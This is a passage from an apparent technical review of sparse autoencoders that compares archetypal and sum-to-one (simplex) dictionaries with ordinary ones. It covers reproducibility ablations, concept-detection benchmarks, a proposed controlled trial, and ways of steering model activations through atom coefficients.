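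The atoms are not archetypes in the older sense either. Alcacer and colleagues note that the constraint limits where atoms may lie but doesn't push them outwards, and cluster centres are typical points rather than extreme ones.

Fel and colleagues introduced the constraint to make SAEs more reproducible. They trained each method four times with different random seeds, matched the atoms of the resulting dictionaries one to one, and averaged the cosine similarities of the matched pairs. On DINOv2, the TopK SAE scored 0.542 and the relaxed archetypal SAE 0.927, with almost the same reconstruction quality. A score near 0.5 could mean that about half the concepts reappear in a rerun and the other half are new, as Fel and colleagues interpret it, or that every atom has a mediocre match.

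Semi-nonnegative factorization scored 0.925 in the same comparison with no constraint on its atoms, so a high score evidently doesn't require atoms that are mixtures of data.

### Removing the constraint

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung attribute the high score of archetypal SAEs to how their atoms are initialized. In the reference implementation, every run starts its atoms at the same cluster centres, so any two runs have identical dictionaries before training begins. These runs differ in their encoder weights and the order of the data, while runs of the TopK SAEs in the comparison also start from different random atoms.

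Brzozowski and Chung separated the effect of the constraint from that of the shared starting point by removing the constraint and keeping the starting point. They used DINOv2 activations for images of rabbits, from the public example by Fel and colleagues, and activations from layer 6 of Pythia 160M. The distance in the table is one minus the average cosine similarity of matched atoms, so lower values mean more similar dictionaries. R² is the fraction of variance explained.

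| Version | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 R² | Pythia distance | Pythia R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal SAE without the constraint, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| TopK SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

On both models, the dictionaries were more similar without the constraint. On Pythia, the constraint also raised the unexplained variance from 8.6% to 24.2%. The last two rows agree exactly because an archetypal SAE without its constraint is a TopK SAE that starts from the cluster centres. They come from two programs running the same method, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

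The table shows that a shared start is enough for similar dictionaries, but it leaves open whether the constraint would bring runs together from different starts. To test this, Brzozowski and Chung gave each archetypal SAE its own random mixing weights and offsets and followed the distance between two runs over 50 million tokens of training on Pythia. This time they measured the average distance from each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary:

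| Version | Distance at the end |
|---|---|
| TopK SAE, random start | About 0.17 |
| Archetypal SAE, random start | About 0.35 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0 |

The archetypal runs with random starts began about 0.88 apart and moved closer together at roughly half the rate of the TopK runs. The distance between runs with a shared start was zero throughout, so their agreement at the end is not evidence of convergence. Brzozowski and Chung call agreement at the end "stability" and convergence from different starts "stabilization."

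Brzozowski and Chung also question how researchers measure similarity. The atoms (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean they point in opposite directions. Atoms close to a data mean that is far from the origin therefore have high cosine similarity whatever they represent. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their data, which would prevent this. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying library, though the published scores may have come from different code. They centre the activations in their own experiments, so their ablation doesn't depend on whether Fel and colleagues standardised the data.

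They note that they used the reference implementation's settings without searching for better ones, and that longer training might change how the methods rank. They tested only one image class and one layer of one language model, and they leave open whether the constraint has other benefits. Fel and colleagues report one possible benefit, from a test on images that each combine four objects. On DINOv2, the strength of a single atom predicted whether a given object was present with 94% accuracy for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81% for the TopK SAE. The ablation did not repeat that test.

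Teams that want to reuse one set of labels can start from the same published cluster centres, which will help keep their atoms aligned. But this agreement can't show that the atoms reflect something in the network, because the atoms would agree to some extent even if the centres were arbitrary.

### Archetypal analysis of network layers

Wedenborg, Dorszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Latent Representations of Neural Networks with Archetypal Analysis*, use the original form of archetypal analysis, in which the coefficients for both the codes and the atoms are nonnegative and sum to one. They analyse convolutional networks and vision transformers layer by layer on several classification tasks, and explain individual decisions as mixtures of extreme points. They describe the archetypes as robust and independent of the dataset. Agreement across datasets would be stronger evidence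 of reproducibility than agreement between runs that share both their data and their starting atoms.

*The Polytopal Neural Network*, from an overlapping group, builds the simplex rule into the network itself. After selected layers, the network replaces each activation with a mixture of learned archetypes and passes only the mixture on. This costs some accuracy:

| Task | Archetypes | Accuracy with mixtures | Accuracy without |
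|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 128 | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 25 | 91.7% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.46% | 94.47% |

The ImageNet models mix vectors with 256 entries, so both have fewer archetypes than dimensions, and the result on unique codes can apply. It guarantees one best code for a given set of archetypes, but not that a second training run would find the same set. The second run would also produce a different network, so the archetypes' positions would not be comparable, and one would have to compare the codes that the two networks give to the same images.

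### A protocol for comparing runs

A fair test of either rule on a fixed network could go as follows:

1. Subtract the same mean activation from the data in every run, before any clustering.
2. Give each run its own random atoms, encoder weights and data order. If the atoms start from cluster centres, repeat the clustering for each run with a new seed and a new sample of activations.
3. Measure the distance between the dictionaries before training and at regular intervals afterwards.
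4. At the end, match the atoms one to one and report the whole distribution of similarities as well as the average.
5. Repeat the test with a shared start, and report it separately.

Before training, the distance between the dictionaries should be close to the distance between two random ones. For random dictionaries of 4,096 atoms with 768 entries each, an atom's nearest neighbour in the other dictionary is at a cosine distance of about 0.87. A much lower value at the first measurement means that the runs are not independent.

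One-to-one matching matters because comparing nearest neighbours can fail to detect missing atoms. Suppose one run finds three near-copies of an atom, and the other finds that atom and two unrelated ones. All three copies have a nearest neighbour with a similarity close to 1, but one-to-one matching leaves two of them without a good match. The nearest-neighbour distance takes less compute, though, and is good enough for following a run during training.

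It also helps to say which atoms are included when measuring reproducibility. Brzozowski and Chung describe two groups that disagree about whether TopK SAEs are more or less reproducible than SAEs with an L1 penalty. One group suggested that differences in how many atoms never become active may explain part of the conflict.

For simplex dictionaries, distances between atoms are the better measure, since cosines depend on the origin. Alcacer and colleagues match archetypes by distance and compute

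1 − (average squared distance between matched atoms) / (total variance of the data)

which equals 1 for identical dictionaries. They pair it with a similarity score for the codes, since two runs can have similar errors and still divide the activations differently. Both scores can also guide the choice of dictionary size. For an aerial image of farmland in Indiana with 200 wavelengths per pixel, Alcacer and colleagues settled on six archetypes, the largest number that repeated runs recovered reliably.

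## Comparing the two constraints on the same activations

Researchers have trained two SAEs with sum-to-one codes, SpaDE and the Sparsemax SAE, on the same activations as ordinary SAEs. Single atoms of the sum-to-one SAEs usually picked out labelled concepts better than single atoms of the ordinary ones. However, the SAEs in both comparisons also differed in other ways, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from the sum-to-one constraint.

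### F1 and normalized error

Hindupur and colleagues compared SpaDE with ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on four kinds of data in which every activation belongs to one known concept. They score each pair of an atom and a concept by F1. Precision is the fraction of the activations that turn the atom on that belong to the concept, and recall is the fraction of the concept's activations that turn the atom on:

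F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, an atom that is active on all 1,000 activations of one concept and on 2,000 others has a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.5. Any coefficient above 0.000001 counts as active, which penalises SAEs whose codes contain many tiny coefficients.

The normalized error is the mean squared error on a concept's activations divided by their variance. An SAE that always returned the concept's average activation would score 1. A score of 0.2 means the SAE explains 80% of the variation within the concept.

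### Six clusters in the plane

The first dataset has six round clusters of points at 60-degree intervals, alternately 1 and 3 units from the origin. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest. The inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so no line can isolate any of them.

On an outer cluster, the best atoms of the ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE SAEs all reached an F1 of 1. On an inner cluster, SpaDE again reached 1, while ReLU and JumpReLU reached at most about 0.5, the score of a half-plane that contains the inner cluster and its two outer neighbours. Tilting the boundary to exclude one neighbour can raise the score to 2/3, but no half-plane can do much better, so more training would not have closed the gap.

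TopK's geometry doesn't explain why it did only moderately well on both kinds of cluster. The clusters lie in six different directions, so with four atoms pointing at each cluster, TopK could isolate all of them even at k = 4, the smallest value in the experiment. But a few atoms are enough to reconstruct points in a plane, and squared error doesn't penalize an atom for activating on several clusters. At high k, the TopK SAE used only two atoms as axes for all the data. SpaDE's distance penalty, however, favours local atoms, so it may explain part of SpaDE's success.

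K-means with six centres, whose codes are the simplest kind of simplex code, would also score close to 1 on every cluster. The experiment therefore shows that local atoms are useful, but not that fractional shares are. All four SAEs had similar reconstruction errors, so the experiment also shows that reconstruction error is a poor guide to concept detection.

### Clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions

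The second dataset has five clusters of 128-entry vectors. The clusters vary along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions but have the same total variance. A good SAE should use more atoms for clusters that vary along more dimensions.

TopK can't vary the number of active atoms, because k is the same for every activation. Its normalized error on a cluster fell below 0.2 only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, which for the smallest cluster meant k = 8. The other three SAEs varied the number of active atoms, and their error stayed below 0.2 for nearly all clusters and settings. At one setting, SpaDE's number of active atoms matched the dimension of each cluster almost exactly.

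The number of active atoms can vary without the simplex, since it also varies with ReLU and JumpReLU. BatchTopK, which keeps the largest coefficients across a batch of activations, also lets the number vary, but Hindupur and colleagues did not include it. SpaDE's atoms stayed specific to one cluster at both sparsity levels shown, an advantage over ReLU and JumpReLU, whose atoms did so only when the codes were very sparse.

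### A grammar model and DINOv2

For the third test, Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial English-like grammar and used the parts of speech as concepts. SpaDE's best atoms reached an F1 of 1. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored lower, and the sparsity at which they did best differed between parts of speech. The comparison favored these older SAEs, because their scores were the best from a sweep of settings, while SpaDE used settings chosen on the artificial clusters.

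The last test used DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet classes, with 1,500 images per class. SpaDE had the best atoms in all ten classes and an F1 of 1 in four of them: tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), French horn and gas pump. The dictionaries had 200 atoms for activations with 768 entries. Sorting activations into ten classes with so few atoms is closer to clustering than to the usual search for thousands of overlapping features.

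### Other differences between SpaDE and ordinary SAEs

The constraint is only one of several things that set SpaDE apart in these tests:

| | ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs | SpaDE |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | Strengths | Shares |
| Score of an atom | Inner product with the activation | Distance to a prototype |
| Main sparsity method | L1 penalty, penalty on the number of active atoms, or fixed k | Distance-weighted penalty |
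| Scale of the scores | Fixed factor | Learned factor λ |
| Bias before the encoder | Yes | No |
| Atom length | Normalized | Free |

Testing sparsemax with ordinary inner products and no distance penalty would show what the constraint does without the distances. Adding the distance penalty to a ReLU SAE would show whether the penalty alone can make atoms local.

The data also suit SpaDE, because competition between atoms can help only when concepts exclude each other. When several concepts are present at once, competition could suppress atoms that should be active.

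Low co-occurrence is also weaker evidence than it looks. Hindupur and colleagues measure it as the cosine similarity between two atoms' coefficients across the data, and a fixed sum can lower this number without changing which atoms are active. Suppose features A and B are independent and each is present in half of the activations:

| Features present | Strengths of A and B | Shares of A and B |
|---|---|---|
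| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0), with another atom taking the whole share |
| Only A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Only B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

If the four cases are equally common, the cosine similarity is 0.5 for the strengths and 0.2 for the shares. On/off values give 0.5 under both rules, so they are better for comparing co-occurrence.

### The Sparsemax SAE on GPT-2 Small

*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* compares the Sparsemax SAE with five others on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Each SAE trained on a billion tokens. The normalized errors on held-out web text were:

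| SAE | 3,072 atoms | 6,144 atoms | 12,288 atoms | 24,576 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.039 |
| TopK | 0.014 | 0.059 | 0.010 | 0.055 |
| BatchTopK | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| JumpReLU | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| ReLU | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.059 |
| Gated | 0.078 | 0.092 | 0.129 | 0.489 |

The Sparsemax SAE has the lowest error at every size, but the comparison doesn't control for the number of active atoms. TopK used 32 and BatchTopK averaged 32. The Sparsemax SAE has no preset number, and the paper reports how many it used for images but not for text. If it used several hundred atoms per token, a lower error would be unsurprising.

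The errors also change with dictionary size in a way that suggests a technical problem. Doubling the TopK dictionary from 3,072 to 6,144 atoms quadruples the error, and doubling it again lowers the error to 0.010. A larger dictionary can contain every atom of a smaller one, so with the same k its best possible error can't be higher. The Sparsemax SAE's error jumps at the same sizes, so the cause is probably in some part of the training or evaluation that the SAEs share.

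The effect on GPT-2's prediction loss is even harder to interpret. For TopK, the reported change is +0.31 with 12,288 atoms and −1.26 with 24,576. Imperfect reconstructions should make predictions worse in both cases, so the signs should agree. If we ignore the signs, the Sparsemax SAE has the smallest change at three of the four sizes.

### The Sparsemax SAE on CLIP

The image experiments use CLIP, a model that maps images and text to vectors in the same space. CLIP can do zero-shot classification, which means classifying an image without training on the classes, by finding the class name whose vector is closest to the image's.

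To test an SAE, the paper selects for each class the n atoms that are most often active on its training images. It sets all other coefficients to zero, puts the reconstruction back into CLIP and measures accuracy. On ImageNet, where the unmodified CLIP model scores 67.3%, the results were:

| SAE | 1 atom | 5 atoms | 10 atoms | 50 atoms | All 49,152 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax | 10.9% | 33.5% | 42.1% | 59.9% | 65.1% |
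| BatchTopK | 1.6% | 15.6% | 27.8% | 58.5% | 61.1% |
| TopK | 3.4% | 8.3% | 32.6% | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| Gated | 5.6% | 12.9% | 35.5% | 50.2% | 62.5% |
| JumpReLU | 3.5% | 17.6% | 35.0% | 40.9% | 63.0% |
| ReLU | 3.1% | 15.8% | 22.2% | 34.9% | 63.7% |

The Sparsemax SAE also had the best average over 11 datasets for 1, 5, 10 and 50 atoms, and its lead was clearest with few atoms. On photographs of pets, however, ReLU was better with one atom (27.0% against 25.2%), and TopK was better with 50 (79.6% against 77.4%).

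Keeping only a few atoms may favour simplex dictionaries. A simplex atom close to the data resembles a whole activation, so it can point in roughly the right direction by itself, whereas an orthant atom may be only one component of the activation. For example, a single atom near (3, 1) preserves almost all of the activation (3, 1), while keeping only (3, 0) loses the second component. The high accuracy with one atom could therefore mean that the atom is a good prototype of its class, rather than that it isolates one of the class's features.

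The choice of atoms may also reveal an image's label, because the description suggests that the test uses the atoms of the image's true class. This might explain why several SAEs beat CLIP on satellite photographs. With 50 atoms, the Sparsemax SAE scored 47.8% and TopK 47.0%, compared with 38.6% for unmodified CLIP. The paper attributes such gains to the SAEs removing noise.

The SAEs were also trained only briefly, on 2.6 million image patches (about 53 per atom), so part of the difference could come from how fast each method learns.

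The images that activated a given atom were more alike for the Sparsemax SAE, with an average score of 0.35 compared with 0.16 for the ReLU SAE. However, the ReLU SAE left less variance unexplained (9.8% compared with 12.9%).

### Replacing ReLU with sparsemax

The same paper changes the encoder and the activation function separately, which comes closer than any other published result to a test of the constraint alone. These are the ImageNet accuracies with 50 atoms:

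| Encoder | ReLU | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.87% | 55.32% |
| Cross-attention | 36.33% | 59.95% |

In the ordinary encoder, replacing ReLU with sparsemax raises accuracy by 20 points. Switching to the cross-attention encoder adds only 1.5 points with ReLU and 4.6 with sparsemax, so most of the improvement comes from the activation function. With all atoms in use, the ordinary encoder's accuracy rises only from 63.67% to 64.74%. Sparsemax therefore mainly concentrates the information about a class in fewer atoms.

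Replacing ReLU with sparsemax still doesn't isolate the effect of the sum-to-one rule, because it also removes the L1 penalty, which causes shrinkage, and can alter the number of active atoms. TopK and BatchTopK have no L1 penalty either, and with 50 atoms they score 56.1% and 58.5%, compared with 55.32% for the ordinary encoder with sparsemax. Nonnegative coefficients without the sum-to-one rule can therefore improve on ReLU by 20 points.

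Other explanations for the advantage are less plausible when the test keeps fewer atoms. When it keeps five, the ordinary encoder with sparsemax scores 29.9%, compared with 15.6% for BatchTopK and 8.3% for TopK.

The number of active atoms also matters. The Sparsemax SAE used 24 per sample on average, so the paper retrained TopK and BatchTopK with K = 24 in place of 32 and tested them on photographs of food:

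| SAE | 1 atom | 50 atoms | All atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 32 | 8.6% | 57.9% | 55.0% |
| TopK, K = 24 | 1.0% | 66.8% | 47.7% |
| BatchTopK, K = 32 | 6.5% | 68.4% | 75.4% |
| BatchTopK, K = 24 | 7.4% | 69.4% | 75.6% |
| Sparsemax | 26.1% | 69.5% | 80.0% |

The Sparsemax SAE's lead over BatchTopK shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.1 with 50 atoms. The Sparsemax SAE still leads clearly with one atom or with all of them, although in this table it also has the cross-attention encoder.

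Sparsemax may also help by using more atoms for complicated inputs, but other methods can do that without a fixed sum. *AdaptiveK* (2025), for example, adjusts the number of active atoms to the complexity of the text.

### Larger language models and standard benchmarks

The only published result for SpaDE on a large language model is in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, which trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B with 500 million tokens. SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance, while 25 SAEs with nonnegative codes explained between 84% and 96%. The paper gives the width and sparsity setting of those 25 but not of SpaDE, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the sum-to-one constraint.

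The paper also proves a result that gives a reason to expect difficulties. Suppose each activation is the sum of two points, one from each of two circles of radius 1 that lie in perpendicular planes through the origin. Any atom within 0.1 of the data is then at least 0.9 away from either circle. Each such atom therefore represents a pair of positions, one on each circle, rather than a position on a single circle. SpaDE's penalty favours atoms close to the data, but long atoms combined with a zero atom can avoid the problem.

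*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared eight kinds of SAE on OthelloGPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Two were sum-to-one SAEs: SpaDE and a variant that scores atoms by cosine similarity. The task was to detect illegal moves from the distance between the codes for consecutive turns. Performance was the probability that a random illegal move scores higher than a random legal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Raw activations reached 0.68, and a Gated SAE, which has nonnegative codes, did best at about 0.75. Because the task relies on distances between codes, it may favour SAEs that preserve magnitude.

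At default settings, the average number of active atoms ranged from 32.5 to 1,808 across the SAEs, so Cao and colleagues matched them more closely by choosing versions with 184 to 260. They note that one difference remained, because five of the SAEs were trained on raw activations and the other three, including both sum-to-one SAEs, on standardized ones.

SAEBench is a common benchmark for language-model SAEs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the benchmark's baseline collection of 252 SAEs, which covers seven architectures at three widths and six sparsity levels on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. The collection includes ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, all with ordinary nonnegative codes. There appear to be no published SAEBench scores for sum-to-one SAEs.

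### A fair trial

A fair trial would give every version the same linear encoder, v = Wᵀx + b, and change only what happens to the scores v. It needs three versions:

| Version | Code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | z = BatchTopK(v) | b_d + Dz |
| Shares | p = sparsemax(λv) | Dp |
| Shares and total | p = sparsemax(λv), T = ReLU(u·x + c) | b_d + T·Dp |

The third version learns a vector u and a number c to compute the total T separately. If T were instead the sum of an ordinary code, and p were that code divided by its sum, the third version would be the same as the first. Comparing the second and third versions shows how much worse the results are without the total. The first and third can reach the same reconstructions, so comparing them shows the effect of letting one atom's share grow only if others shrink.

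The other conditions should be as follows:

- **Width and active atoms:** All versions have the same number of atoms and the same average number of active ones. BatchTopK is the right partner for sparsemax because both let the number vary between activations. Adjusting λ during training can keep the sparsemax versions at the target. Linear scores help here, since the cosine variant on OthelloGPT never had more than about 183 active atoms at any setting.
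- **Inputs:** Subtract one mean from all activations and divide them by one constant, which preserves differences in magnitude. Leave out the first position, whose activation in OthelloGPT has a length of about 300, compared with 23 elsewhere.
- **Atom length:** Atoms have length one in the first and third versions and any length in the second.
- **Training:** Use the same data, number of steps and treatment of inactive atoms, with no L1 or distance penalty. Tune the learning rate for each version with the same number of attempts.

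*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) is a useful template for this comparison. It covers five architectures at six sparsity levels, all with 16,384 atoms. Its unit-length atoms would have to change for the sum-to-one version.

The trial should also include SAEs with frozen random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained such SAEs alongside normal ones, with the same initialization, data order and hyperparameters. If one rule leads by the same margin when the atoms are random and fixed, its advantage doesn't come from learning better atoms. Training each of those SAEs on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. Three versions at three sparsity levels with three random seeds would take about 324 GPU hours, not counting the frozen controls.

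Four measurements would cover the main uses of an SAE:

1. **Reconstruction:** Report the normalized error on held-out activations at each sparsity level. With k active atoms, the first and third versions both store k independent numbers, because k shares contain only k − 1 and the total adds one. The second version stores one fewer.
2. **Effect on the model's loss:** Insert the reconstruction and compute (H_SAE − H₀)/(H_clean − H₀), where H_clean is the normal loss and H₀ is the loss with the activation set to zero. For losses of 3.5 with the SAE, 3 normally and 8 with zeros, the result is 0.9, so the SAE preserves 90% of the layer's contribution.
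3. **Concept detection:** Use concepts that overlap as well as concepts that exclude each other. OthelloGPT has both, since each of the 64 squares is empty, the player's or the opponent's, and one activation describes all the squares. Cao and colleagues turn coefficients into on/off values at several fractions of each atom's maximum, which is fairer than counting every tiny coefficient. Results with one atom and with small groups should be separate, because a prototype does well alone.
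4. **Reproducibility:** Compare runs with independent random starts, using distances between atoms for the shares version.

The pattern across the three versions would then narrow down the explanation:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the shares version falls behind | The total carries information that the analysis needs |
| Both versions with shares detect concepts better | Competition between atoms helps |
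| Only the shares version detects concepts better | Ignoring the total, or treating atoms as points, helps |
| All three perform about equally | Earlier differences came mostly from encoders, penalties or sparsity |

If competition between coefficients helps only with concepts that exclude each other, the sum-to-one constraint would suit groups of alternatives, such as the three states of one square, better than a whole dictionary.

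## Changing activations through the coefficients

If an atom stands for legal language, raising its coefficient while the model runs should make the output use more legal language, and removing the atom should make it use less. Steering means changing activations to push the output toward a concept. The two coefficient rules lead to different edits.

### Adding an atom or moving toward it

Under the orthant rule, steering adds a multiple of the atom:

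x′ = x + αdᵢ

This raises coefficient i by α and leaves the other coefficients and the error unchanged. The rule sets no upper limit on α.

Under the simplex rule, one share can grow only if others shrink, so steering moves the activation part of the way toward the atom:

x′ = (1 − t)x + t·dᵢ, with t between 0 and 1

Moving an activation a fraction t of the way toward atom i changes share i from zᵢ to (1 − t)zᵢ + t and multiplies every other share, as well as the error, by 1 − t. At t = 1 the activation equals the atom, and the edit can go no further. For example, moving halfway toward the second atom changes the shares from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.6). With nonnegative coefficients, adding 3 units of the second atom changes the strengths from (4, 1) to (4, 4), leaving the first feature as strong as before.

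The parts that shrink include information unrelated to the concept, such as which word the token is and where it is in the sentence. The tokens' activations also become more alike. If two activations are 10 apart, moving both halfway toward an atom leaves them 5 apart, while adding the same vector to both keeps them 10 apart. At t = 1, all edited tokens have the same activation.

The two edits are nevertheless closely related, because

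(1 − t)x + t·dᵢ = (1 − t)(x + (t/(1 − t))·dᵢ)

Moving toward an atom therefore gives the same direction as adding t/(1 − t) copies of it, which is one copy at t = 0.5 and four at t = 0.8. The results differ only in length, so a sublayer that follows RMSNorm receives the same input in both cases. A very large addition therefore outweighs the rest of the activation just as a t close to 1 does. The length still affects how much later updates can change the vector's direction.

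### Removing a feature

To remove a feature from an orthant code, one sets its strength to zero, which subtracts zᵢdᵢ from the activation and changes nothing else. A removed share has to go somewhere. Take the atoms (10, 0) and (0, 10), the shares (0.8, 0.2) and the activation (8, 2), and suppose the data mean is (5, 5). There are three ways to remove the first atom:

| Where the share of 0.8 goes | New code | New activation |
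|---|---|---|
| To the remaining atoms, by rescaling | 1 of the second atom | (0, 10) |
| To a zero atom | 0.2 of the second atom, 0.8 of the zero atom | (0, 2) |
| To a mean atom | 0.2 of the second atom, 0.8 of the mean atom | (4, 6) |

After we remove an atom with share pᵢ, rescaling divides the remaining shares by 1 − pᵢ so that they sum to one again. Removing a share of 0.01 hardly changes the others, removing 0.8 multiplies them by five, and removing 0.99 multiplies them by 100, along with any errors in them. If the removed share is 1, the others are all zero and can't be rescaled.

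The right choice depends on the question:

- **What does this atom's contribution do?** Use a zero atom. This is the same edit as setting a strength to zero. It depends on where the origin lies, and the result may be far from any real activation.
- **What happens if the token carries only typical information?** Use a mean atom. The result stays closer to the data, but the mean usually contains some of the removed feature. In the example, the activation still has 4 of its 8 units along the first axis.
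- **What if this alternative were ruled out?** Rescale. This is correct when the shares are probabilities. If an activation gives 0.4 to the riverside sense of "bank" and 0.6 to the financial sense, ruling out the riverside should raise the other share to 1.

After rescaling, the output may change because one feature was removed or because the others grew. Comparing the result with the zero-atom version may not show which, because (0, 10) and (0, 2) point in the same direction and look identical after RMSNorm. The mean atom gives a more useful comparison. If a code has several groups, each with its own total, the coefficients should be rescaled only within the affected group, so that ruling out "rabbit" doesn't change the shares for position.

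### Whether steering has an end point

Fel, Wang and colleagues argue that if their Minkowski Representation Hypothesis is true, steering should saturate, because a concept is then a point or a bounded region. Once an activation reaches that landmark, steering further doesn't strengthen the concept's signal and moves the activation away from the data. They suggest this could explain why strong steering with SAE atoms stops helping or even backfires, and they recommend measuring the distance to the landmark and stopping when the activation reaches it.

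Suppose the landmark is at (0, 3) and the activation is at (3, 0). Adding α units of (0, 1) moves the activation to (3, α). It is closest to the landmark at α = 3, where it is still 3 units away, and it moves away as α increases further. Moving the activation straight toward the landmark instead reduces the distance from about 4.2 to zero.

This is so far a prediction. The experiments in *Into the Rabbit Hull* examine the geometry of DINOv2's activations, and its picture of steering is a schematic drawing. The failure of strong steering is also weak evidence for landmarks, because ordinary directions lead to the same expectation. Take an activation of length 10 and a perpendicular atom of length one:

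| Units added | Cosine with the atom | Size of the original part after scaling to length one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

The cosine can't exceed 1, so the gains level off while the rest of the activation fades. One could separate the two explanations by placing an activation at the supposed landmark and then increasing its length without changing its direction. The concept's effect should weaken if the landmark matters and stay about the same if only direction does.

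### Separating angle from length

Aparin and Gaintseva, who found using probes that concept information lies almost entirely in an activation's direction, also steered seven language models while controlling the angle and length of activations separately. For each of four datasets, they used the difference between the mean activations of positive and negative examples as the steering direction. They then rotated every token's activation until its cosine with that direction reached a target γ, and multiplied the activation's original length by a factor β.

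They measured success at the task, such as the rate of positive continuations, and perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is the exponential of the average next-token loss. Averaged over models and datasets, the results were:

| Target cosine γ | Task gain in points, β = 1 | Task gain in points, β = 1.2 | Perplexity ratio, β = 1 | Perplexity ratio, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
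| 0.3 | 6.03 | 6.02 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 6.72 | 7.33 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 3.45 | 4.83 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

The task gain peaks at a cosine of 0.5 and falls at 0.7 even when the length stays fixed, so strong steering can reduce the gain without making activations too long. A cosine of 0.3 gives most of the gain and raises perplexity by about 70% instead of eightfold.

Aparin and Gaintseva describe length as a way to control stability, since increasing it by 20% nearly halves the perplexity at 0.7. The model is then less damaged but still hardly usable. The perplexity ratio falls from 151.8 to 83.5, which means the rise in loss falls only from about 5.0 to about 4.4.

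They suggest that extra length leaves room for other information, which fits the geometry. At fixed length and a cosine of 0.7, the part of the activation perpendicular to the steering direction has length √(1 − 0.7²), or 71% of the original activation's length. When the activation is made 1.2 times as long (β = 1.2), this rises to 86%. Plain addition doesn't change the perpendicular part. When Aparin and Gaintseva chose the amount added to each token so that it reached the same cosine, perplexity at high γ was usually much lower than with fixed length. Simplex edits may therefore also raise perplexity, because they shrink everything except the target.

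Anyone who steers by changing coefficients, under either rule, should report the changes in the activation's angle and length, because α or t alone doesn't determine them.

### Moving toward the centres of regions

Published tests that edit fitted simplex shares in a language model are hard to find. The closest is in *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran et al.), which steers a model by moving its activation toward the centre of an MFA region. MFA's region weights are probabilities rather than fitted shares, so the experiment tests this kind of edit but not simplex codes.

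To choose an edit for each method, they tried both on 100 MFA centres and 100 SAE atoms at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. The model continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best strength for each centre or atom:

| | Moving toward it | Adding it |
|---|---|---|
| MFA centres | 0.24 | 0.124 |
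| SAE atoms | 0.177 | 0.195 |

The averages have standard errors of up to about 0.02, so the difference for SAE atoms could be due to chance, but the difference for centres is too large to be explained that way.

The reason addition does so badly with centres is less clear. If Shafran and colleagues added the centres at full length, half of their additive settings gave directions within the range covered by the other edit. The gap would then have to come from differences in length, perhaps together with the coarser spacing of the additive settings. A centre includes the average activation, so adding a whole centre adds a second average to the vector and roughly doubles its length, far beyond the 20% that helped in Aparin and Gaintseva's experiment. Subtracting the average from the centre before adding it would make the comparison fairer.

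In the main experiment, with 250 centres or atoms per layer, moving activations toward MFA centres had about twice the median score of adding SAE atoms on Gemma-2-2B. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median was about a third higher, except at layer 8. The two methods differ in both their atoms and how they edit activations, so the gain can't be attributed to either difference alone. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than both methods. The MFA strengths tried ranged from t = 0.15 to 0.80, so the experiment didn't test moving activations all the way to a centre or past it.

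In the continent task, the centres alone were enough to isolate the variable. In a further control, Shafran and colleagues found that a single region, which has no shares to divide, did equally well on that group of tasks, which weakens the case for shares there. On the multiple-choice task for Gemma, however, a single region scored 35.0 and the full mixture 80.2, so dividing the space mattered.

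### Nonnegative strengths without an SAE

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, tested how well nonnegative coefficients work without a trained encoder by applying semi-nonnegative matrix factorization to the neuron values inside MLP layers. They kept only the largest 1% of each atom's entries in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and 5% in GPT-2 Small, so each atom involves a small group of neurons. Multiplying an atom by the MLP's output weights gives the vector the atom adds to the residual stream.

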